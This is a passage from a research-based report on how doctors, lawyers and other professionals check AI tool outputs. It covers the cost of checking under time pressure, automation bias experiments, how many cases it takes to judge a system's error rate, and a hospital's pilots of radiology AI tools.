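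The finding about attitudes needs some caution because the 11 studies measured different things, including trust in AI and confidence in one's own ability, and none tested whether these attitudes affected performance. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, but Jackson and colleagues cite two further studies of real use, in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgement and patient outcomes did not change.

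The review can be reconciled with the hospital study, where attitudes to AI were similar but behaviour differed. Attitudes could explain why two doctors respond differently to the same tool, while the tool and the available evidence explain why whole departments differ. The breast radiologists could be enthusiastic about AI and still think their own tool was a waste of time.

### Results that professionals can't check or overrule

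Researchers have found similar differences outside medicine. Anthony (2021), in *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, spent two years studying four groups in an investment bank. The groups validated their financial analyses in two ways, and some groups trusted tools they did not understand.

Some professionals cannot ignore the result. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares loan consultants at a German bank, seed sorters at a plant biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. AI tools had taken over decisions that these experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule these decisions but still had to present them to customers or managers.

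Professionals who could not question the AI's decisions tried to explain them to clients. Experts who learned what their clients needed and adapted their explanations to it made clients more willing to accept the decisions and strengthened their own authority. Those who did not left clients with decisions they could neither understand nor support. But a client's acceptance does not show that a decision is right. The loan consultants had a one-page set of rules that only approximated why the AI rejected a loan, so a customer could be satisfied with an explanation that was not quite accurate.

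City planners use forecasts that nobody can fully check for decades. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, studied two American planning organisations, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-based simulation that predicts the effects of policies 20 years ahead. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the research, *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), describes how differently the two organisations presented the simulation's results.

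Ocean's planners showed the public detailed 3D graphics and told them what would happen. People took the forecasts for reality and saw little need for the planners. Mountain's planners limited the detail, used ordinary charts and treated the simulation as one aid to their own judgement, and they kept their authority. The study drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. It does not show that Mountain made better plans, but Mountain's planners left people more room to doubt a forecast that could easily be wrong.

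Even people who are free to overrule AI may not notice when they should. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between job candidates. Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With moderately biased AI, they favoured the same group it did, and when the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. The participants weren't doing real hiring, but a recruiter could easily make the same mistake, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own and the bias becomes apparent only across many candidates.

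## How does shortage of time affect checking?

People short of time tend to rely on AI more and check its results less. This can be sensible if the system is rarely wrong, but someone who has never tested it doesn't know how often it is wrong.

### When is a check worth the time?

A check is worth doing if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. The expected benefit is the chance that the result is wrong, times the chance that the check catches the error, times the harm avoided by catching it.

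Suppose a lawyer can check a chatbot's summary of a case in 3 minutes. The check catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses takes 60 minutes to fix later. If a share *p* of the summaries is wrong, a check saves *p* × 0.8 × 60 = 48*p* minutes on average. This is more than the 3 minutes the check takes only if *p* is above 3/48, or 6.25%.

Checking 100 of the chatbot's summaries takes 300 minutes. This saves 720 minutes if 15% of the summaries are wrong, but only 96 if 2% are. A lawyer who has never tested the chatbot doesn't know its error rate, so she can't tell whether checking saves more time than it takes.

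Shortage of time raises the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. If a professional is so busy that losing 3 minutes hurts as much as losing 6 would on a quiet day, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 12.5%. If hurrying also halves the share of errors she catches, that threshold rises to 25%.

Hurrying probably makes checks worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors answered questions about obstetrics and gynaecology without AI. Their accuracy fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under time limits, or to 56.5% when adjusted for question difficulty. A doctor who can't judge a case well in a hurry is unlikely to notice when an AI system gets it wrong.

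People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. She can correct it in ten minutes, but missing it leads to a loss of ten hours. If the AI is wrong in 10% of tasks, she does best to check each result for about 12 minutes. If she wrongly believes that it errs in only 1%, she checks for less than a minute. She appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors leave her and everyone affected 33.5 minutes worse off overall. If she instead believed the AI to be ten times worse than it is, the loss would be only 7 minutes. In this model, it is safer to check an untested system too much than too little.

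### Accepting everything or ignoring everything

If every summary looks equally plausible, the lawyer has the same reason to check each one, so she should check them all or accept them all, depending on how often she thinks the chatbot is wrong. Lijo found nearly all-or-nothing checking in an experiment, although the reviewer was an AI model rather than a person. When Lijo told the model that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

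The lawyer can also ignore the chatbot and do the work herself. Suppose she can write a summary in 20 minutes, while properly checking the chatbot's version takes 18. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong less than a third of the time, her best choice is to accept its summaries unchecked, because the expected harm is equivalent to less than 20 minutes of her time. If she thinks it is wrong more often, her best choice is to write them herself. Checking is never the best choice. Two lawyers with different views of the same chatbot could therefore do opposite things, and neither would learn much about how good it is because neither would check its work.

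*The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a similar argument about regulated firms. A tool that copies details out of documents can be worthwhile even if someone reviews everything, because checking a detail is much quicker than finding it, but a tool for work that depends heavily on judgement may not be, because checking the answer takes nearly as long as reaching it. The breast radiologists, with under three minutes a case, had even less reason to check, because they had already read the scan and ignoring the tool's marks took no time.

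People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 lay participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when checking took less effort, which is one reason to want explanations that make checking quicker. In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

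### Where the model fails

The person who checks a draft is often not the one harmed by a mistake in it. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more productive until somebody uses the wrong figures.

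Suppose the lawyer bears only six of the 60 minutes of harm and her client bears the other 54. Checking then saves her own time only if the chatbot is wrong in more than 62.5% of cases. The threshold for saving time for the two of them combined is still 6.25%.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish them for invented citations, so skipping the check leaves them worse off than doing it. Employers can also reward checking directly. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), such a reward leads more workers to verify results instead of passing them on unchecked.

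*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying for accuracy works less well as AI improves. If a system errs in 10% of cases, checks that catch 80% of errors raise the accuracy of the finished work from 90% to 98%. If it errs in 1%, the same checks raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%. An employer who pays a bonus for each correct result would then need a bonus ten times as large to make the same checks worth a worker's time.

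Some harms are also hard to express in minutes. For these, Lijo suggests working out how bad an error would have to be to make checking worthwhile. If a system errs in 1% of cases, a 3-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile when missing an error is worse than losing 375 minutes. A doctor can tell that missing a cancer is worse than losing 375 minutes without putting a value on a life. But this gives her a reason to check everything, and she may not have time.

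*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so checking a very accurate system may be harder than checking a mediocre one. A reviewer who checks only the output also won't find a precedent that it leaves out.

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) studied the rules on AI for lawyers and courts in New York. The rules draw on a 2024 opinion in which the American Bar Association told lawyers to decide how much to verify AI output based on the tool and the task. This is similar to the model's advice, but lawyers lack the data to follow it because nobody has measured how often each tool fails at each legal task. Williams concludes that a lawyer who can't test a tool must either verify everything or accept a significant risk.

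### Experiments under time pressure

Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests need a minimum percentage to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to make this estimate for 20 images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

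The AI helped on average. When participants worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

However, the countdown made participants rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (copying it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a wrong AI estimate overturned a correct judgement about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, but these mistakes were larger with the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

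Nineteen mistakes in each condition are too few to be sure of this difference, and a countdown is a different kind of time pressure from a backlog of cases. The 7% figure is also too low a measure of how persuasive wrong advice was, because the AI was right in many of the 280 assessments.

Lay participants showed a clearer effect. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 people spent 20 minutes on logic puzzles, prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. Some participants saw timers prompting them to finish each puzzle within a minute. The table compares people who saw the AI's answer at once with people who had to give their own answer first. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that they followed.

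| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, no timer | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| AI first, timer | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, timer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it first. They over-relied on the AI less, but were not significantly more accurate. They could finish 22 puzzles in 20 minutes, compared with roughly 29 for those who saw the AI's answer first. Working faster was a good strategy if a wrong prescription only lost a point, but it may not have been if the mistake killed the alien patient.

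In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off for the same participants. The timers did not significantly increase over-reliance, but people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers were removed. If professionals do the same, they could keep rushing after a busy week ends.

Higher stakes may slow people down without making them more accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who faced losing money took 40% longer to make their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, yet their accuracy fell. This contrasts with the maze study, where money helped. The threat of a loss may distract people in a way that the prospect of a bonus does not.

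*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* describes research outside the laboratory on judges who were supposed to read each case file, reach their own conclusion and compare it with an AI recommendation. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the recommendation without reviewing the file separately. The article also warns that employers who expect AI to save time may leave health workers too little time to oversee it.

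### Before or after forming an opinion?

Doctors who consult AI before forming their own view may do at least as well as those who consult it afterwards. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to one order or the other. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients, and used a version of the language model GPT-4 that compared its view with theirs. Graders scored the doctors' diagnoses, evidence and proposed next steps.

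Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who started with conventional resources, such as Google and medical databases, scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The AI-first group took 631 seconds per case and the other group took 688, but the difference was again not significant. After Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the other group's time rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. However, they decided on this comparison after the trial, and all six doctors came from the same group.

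The AI alone scored 87%, compared with the doctors' 75%, so being swayed by it usually helped. A doctor with a worse system might do better to form her own view first. Even with this system, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases in the AI-second group after doctors saw its advice.

Consulting AI second has another drawback if the doctor tells it what she thinks. The AI may partly repeat her opinion, and she may mistake this for independent confirmation. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in a sample of cases from the AI-second group, its list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first.

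In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany typically described first working out possible diagnoses themselves, then using a chatbot to test them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Doctors can avoid influencing the chatbot by giving it the facts of the case without their own diagnosis.

### Forcing people to pause

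Software can make people think before they see an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of doing this with 199 lay participants, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. Some participants waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, some answered before seeing it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

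When the AI was wrong, participants in these three groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the pauses removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with the pauses and 56% without them. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the pauses also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions.

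Participants found the systems with pauses more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The pauses also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Pauses may not work at all in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

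A pause also takes time on every case, including the many in which the AI is right. For a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day, a 30-second wait would add 50 minutes to the day unless she could read the scan while waiting. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology* that forced pauses could lead doctors to dismiss AI advice even when it is correct, especially in urgent work.

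Gu and colleagues tested a different safeguard, which was to combine three pathologists' decisions by majority vote. In their study, 32 pathology professionals used AI to look for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. The share of marked cells that were actually dividing rose from 82% for one pathologist with AI to 90% for three, and the share of dividing cells they found rose from 82% to 84%. The vote required no discussion, but it took three pathologists' time for each image, so a department already short of time could probably use it only for its most important cases.

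## How many cases must a professional see to judge an AI system?

A few dozen cases are usually enough to show that an AI system is bad. It takes hundreds to tell a good system from a fairly good one, and thousands if the errors that matter are rare. Few professionals see that many during a trial, and many never find out which results were wrong.

### What a run without errors shows

Suppose a lawyer checks 30 of a chatbot's case summaries and finds no mistakes. She may have been lucky. If the chatbot is wrong in a share *p* of cases, it gets one case right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

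By the rule of three, a lawyer who has checked 30 cases without finding an error can be 95% confident only that the system's error rate is below about 10%. After 300 such cases, she can be 95% confident that it is below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

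The table gives exact figures. The last two columns show how often a system that is wrong in 10% or 5% of cases would get through the number of cases in each row without an error.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance if 10% of results are wrong | Chance if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% | 0.6% |
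| 300 | 1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A short trial can make an AI system look better or worse than it is. If 25 doctors each try a system that errs once in ten cases, about three of them will see 20 correct results in a row. If they try a system that errs once in a hundred cases, four or five will still see an error in their first 20. A doctor who was lucky with the worse system may well rate it above the better system, as rated by an unlucky colleague. Very bad systems are easier to spot, because one that is wrong half the time gets through ten cases without an error less than once in a thousand trials.

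How many cases the lawyer needs to see depends on what she wants to decide. In the earlier example, checking a summary was worth her time only if more than 6.25% of summaries were wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, she needs to check 47 summaries and find none wrong, or 75 and find only one wrong. At three minutes each, 47 checks take nearly two and a half hours. That time is well spent if she will use the chatbot for years, but not if she needs it for a single case.

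She could also accept less certainty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for any confidence level, and at 80% confidence the 3 in the rule of three becomes 1.6.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and typical of her work, and that she notices every error. If only 30 of 300 clean summaries were about tax law, the chatbot could still be wrong in nearly 10% of tax cases. Drug safety specialists face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can be applied separately to groups such as older patients.

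It also ignores anything she knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that statisticians should use such knowledge instead of relying on a cautious upper limit. Suppose an earlier test found 50 errors in 1,000 similar summaries. If she checks 20 more and finds no errors, the total becomes 50 errors in 1,020, and her estimate falls only from 5% to 4.9%. Her own trial matters much more if nobody has tested the chatbot, or if the earlier test used very different cases.

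### Choosing between two good systems

Suppose a department wants to choose between a system that is right in 90% of cases and one that is right in 95%. The difference matters, because one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. The number of cases it needs for each system is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference between equally good systems at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference in accuracy, so detecting a small difference takes a great many cases. Telling 90% accuracy from 92.5% takes about 2,000 cases per system.

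A doctor who sees 20 suitable patients a week would need five months to collect 430 cases for just one of the systems. This assumes that each system is tested on its own sample. If the department runs both on the same patients, it may need fewer, since both systems probably fail on some of the same difficult cases. At the extreme, if the better system errs only where the worse one does too, about 160 patients would be enough.

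### When the important cases are rare

A radiologist can learn how many cancers a tool misses only from patients who have cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish mammography trial in which standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day sees one cancer every two days and needs 200 working days, most of a working year, to see 100 cancers.

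Suppose the tool marked 85 of those 100 cancers. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 7 percentage points. After 20,000 mammograms, she would know only that the tool's sensitivity is probably between 78% and 92%. To halve the margin, she would need four times as many cancers, which would take more than three years.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that she eventually learns about every cancer, that nobody disputes the diagnoses, that the cases are independent and that cancer stays equally common. It also assumes that the developer does not change the tool. If an update arrived halfway through the year, she would have only 50 cancers for each version.

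A radiologist can learn how often a tool raises false alarms much faster than she can learn how many cancers it misses. In a week she reads 500 mammograms, nearly all from healthy women. If she can tell which marks are false, that is enough to estimate a specificity of 90% to within 3 points. Learning how many cancers the tool misses may take her a year.

Large trials have the same difficulty. The Swedish trial included 105,934 women, and the 95% interval for the sensitivity of reading with AI still ran from 76.4% to 84.2%.

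Researchers can save time by collecting old cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer and half had stayed healthy for two years. A radiologist could see 100 cancers in two days with such a set. But she may read differently when half the women have cancer, which is one of the questions the study examined. The set also wouldn't directly show what share of a tool's marks are right in ordinary screening.

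### Outcomes that come late or never

Professionals may wait a long time to learn whether a judgment was correct. In the standard-reading group of the Swedish trial, another 1.76 cancers per 1,000 women were found between screening rounds. These made up about a quarter of the group's known cancers, and a radiologist who judged her performance on the day of the scan would have counted those women as healthy.

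Professionals never learn the outcomes of some cases. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so can't observe how the student would have done there. Similarly, when a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, the defendant has little opportunity to reoffend, so the judge can't discover that the score was too high. She can discover only that a low score was wrong, when someone she released commits another crime.

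Some outcomes have too many causes to show whether an AI system's advice was good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) mentions job applications and business decisions. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and isn't hired can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

Professionals also miss errors that they could have found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for studying the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report that found none. The rule of three can account for missed errors. If a user notices only a share *d* of a system's errors, the highest plausible error rate after *n* cases with no noticed errors is about 3/(*n* × *d*). The lawyer's three-minute checks caught 80% of errors, so she needs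 59 clean summaries instead of 47. A doctor who notices only a quarter of a system's errors could see none in 300 cases even if the system is wrong in 4% of them.

An AI system's omissions may be especially hard to notice. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Readers who overlooked those cancers also lost the chance to discover the AI's error. The study was small, and its test set deliberately contained many AI errors, so the effect in ordinary screening could be smaller.

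Whole hospitals can fail to notice that a system performs badly. Hundreds of hospitals in the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model is supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors may well have noticed the false alarms, but when a patient developed sepsis without an alert, they had little reason to think about the model.

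### Judging a system by how often it agrees

A professional who doesn't know the right answers may judge an AI system against her own. This can lead her to prefer the worse of two systems. Suppose she has to answer yes or no and is right in 80% of cases. One system is right in 90%, and its errors are independent of hers. They are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they agree in 74%. Another system makes exactly the same mistakes as she does, so it is right in only 80% of cases. It looks perfect to her because it always agrees with her, but it can't help her correct any of her mistakes.

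Lu and Yin found that people judge an AI system by how often it agrees with them. They asked lay participants to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to meet again. People usually felt confident about the first 20 predictions, and nobody learned the right answers. The model gave the same answer as most people in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, and its agreement with participants affected how much they relied on it in ten more cases. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been in the first 20 cases, and participants then relied on it mostly according to its accuracy.

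*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. Its 493 lay participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The model agreed with each participant on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases, but the level of agreement had little influence on how much they later relied on the model. More agreement made participants more confident in their predictions, but only if they didn't learn the outcomes.

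These results may be compatible. A person learns little about a model from disagreeing with it if she was unsure of her own answer, and Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only in cases that people found hard. They also told participants that the model's probabilities were well calibrated, so participants had less need to judge its quality themselves.

Agreement is probably a better guide for experts, who are more often right when they feel sure. But it can't reveal the mistakes they share with a system, and people seem to prefer systems that make familiar mistakes, even after learning the right answers. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, gave lay participants 25 practice cases and told them after each one whether they and the system had been right. The systems were equally accurate, but some erred where people usually err and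 others where people usually do well. Participants rated the systems with humanlike errors about 6 percentage points more accurate. When they disagreed with one of these systems, they switched to its answer 43% of the time, compared with 26% for the systems with unfamiliar errors.

### Following a system after a run of correct results

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what radiologists do when a system makes mistakes after a run of correct answers. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

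| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They did better than the others but still got most of these cases wrong.

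The ten correct suggestions were weak evidence of quality because they were compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. They may have led the radiologists to follow the wrong suggestions, but all 27 radiologists saw them. Without a comparison group that started differently, nobody can tell whether the radiologists would have followed the wrong suggestions just as often anyway.

Jones and colleagues did vary whether a chatbot's first four answers were right or wrong, in experiments where students discussed reasoning questions with it. In one experiment, students followed wrong advice 67% of the time after four correct answers and 21% of the time after four wrong ones. But the first four answers made no clear difference unless students learned the right answer each time. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust mostly started high and fell when the chatbot proved wrong, rather than building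 up when it was right. If radiologists behave similarly, many may have trusted the supposed AI before it made its first suggestion.

The mammography experiment is also a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Experience may protect doctors better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

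A newer experiment gave clinicians the right answer after every case. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. The first four recommendations were correct, the next two were wrong, and 11 of the 21 were wrong overall. Participants gained points for each good decision and lost points for each bad one.

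They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. (Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones.)

Again, every participant saw the opening run of correct recommendations. There is little sign that it made them unusually trusting. Only 28 of the 68 accepted the first wrong recommendation, a smaller share than for wrong recommendations overall. However, the order of the cases was fixed, so that case may have been easier than the others.

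The participants were less gullible than the 50% figure suggests. They made the right decision in 66% of cases, whereas accepting every recommendation would have been right in 48% and rejecting every one in 52%. They also trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones before learning which were which. But most were nurses, who don't normally make such diagnoses alone, so physicians might have done better.

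After 21 cases, a participant could estimate the system's error rate only to within about 21 percentage points. With that precision, they could tell that the system was often wrong, but not which recommendations to reject.

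## What does an organisation learn from a pilot?

A pilot measures how an AI system performs on an organisation's own cases, which the developer's tests can't do. But the result is only as reliable as the answers the organisation scores the system against, and it applies only to the version tested.

A hospital sees far more patients than any one doctor, so it can collect enough cases much sooner. It still has to decide which answers are correct, and managers at one American hospital found this harder than they expected.

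### Five tools with excellent scores

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers at a large hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they considered five AI tools. The managers were medically trained, and most still worked as radiologists every day or week. The researchers observed 31 meetings, held 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI.

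One tool estimated bone age from a child's hand X-ray. Another outlined brain tumours on MRI scans so that doctors could measure any growth. A third sorted chest X-rays to move urgent patients up the queue. The other two looked for breast cancer, one on mammograms and one on ultrasound images.

The managers began with a figure called AUC, short for "area under the curve". Many AI tools give each case a score that is higher when disease is more likely. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with cancer score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient with cancer with a healthy one, and the patient with cancer scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tool that guesses at random gets about 0.5, and a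 perfect one gets 1.

AUC measures how well a tool ranks patients. Radiologists had used it for decades to compare scanners and software, and the managers expected a tool with an AUC close to 1 to make almost no mistakes. But a doctor also needs a cut-off above which the tool raises an alarm, and if the cut-off is badly chosen, even a tool that ranks patients well can miss most of the disease. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (2026) gives an example from more than 17,000 hospital patients with COVID-19. A model that predicted who would need dialysis had an AUC of 0.928 but identified only 37% of the patients who needed it.

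The table shows what the developers reported, where they got their correct answers, and where the hospital got the answers for its own pilots. The figures for the brain tumour tool measure how far its outlines overlapped with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The other figures are AUCs.

| Tool | Developers' figure | Developers' correct answers | Hospital's correct answers |
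|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | average of three children's radiologists | average of two children's radiologists |
| Brain tumour | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | diagnoses by four radiologists | consensus of two chest radiologists |
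| Mammogram | 0.93 | biopsies | mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | mostly one radiologist's opinion |

The developers of both breast tools also reported that they had beaten radiologists, by 0.11 for mammograms and about 0.05 for ultrasound.

All five tools disappointed the managers in the hospital's own pilots. Lebovitz and colleagues do not report the scores, so it is hard to know how badly the tools performed, but some failures were obvious. When the managers projected the brain tumour tool's results on a screen, one of them, Vivian, called the outline "atrocious" and complained that it included half the scalp. Another manager, Anthony, found much larger discrepancies than he had expected and didn't know why.

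### Whose answers were wrong?

A tool can do badly in a pilot because it doesn't work on the hospital's patients or scanners, because the hospital's experts answer differently from the developers' experts, or because the hospital's experts are wrong. If a radiologist is right in 90% of cases, even a perfect tool will agree with her in only 90%.

The managers first asked whether the developers had used good enough experts. Nadia, who was assessing the bone-age tool, wanted to know whether its answers came from experienced children's radiologists or from college students. After the pilots, the managers began to doubt experts' answers in general, including their own. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," Nadia said. Radiologists use different atlases and methods to judge bone age, and no outside test can show who is right.

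The brain tumour pilot led to the same doubt. The managers looked at an outline drawn by their own neuroradiologist and found patchy areas in the middle of the tumour. Each of them then described a quite different way they would have drawn it. Vivian said that the outline met their standard protocol, but that perhaps the protocol wasn't a good one.

A hospital can find out how much its experts disagree before it scores a tool. In the bone-age pilot, two senior radiologists had already judged each X-ray independently, so the managers could have compared the tool's errors with the gap between the radiologists' answers. If the two radiologists typically differed by eight months, a tool that was eight months away from each of them would be doing about as well as a colleague. Averaging the two answers makes the ground truth a little steadier but hides how much the radiologists disagreed.

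The breast cancer pilots had a different weakness. The developers had used biopsies and long-term follow-up, which can establish whether a woman has cancer. The hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases, with biopsy results or a check after three months for some. Savannah, a manager in breast imaging, pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a negative result was wrong. If a tool marked a real cancer that the radiologist had missed, the hospital would probably have counted the mark as a false alarm, so the tools may have been better than they looked.

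On the other hand, the developers' comparison with radiologists may have made the mammogram tool look better than it was. The managers learned that the radiologists in the developers' study had looked only at the current mammogram, so that they and the tool would have the same information. In practice, radiologists always compare it with earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these radiologists as the source of the ground truth, but also report that the ground truth came from biopsies. If the tool outperformed these radiologists, it did so when they lacked some of their usual evidence.

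### Why three tools went forward

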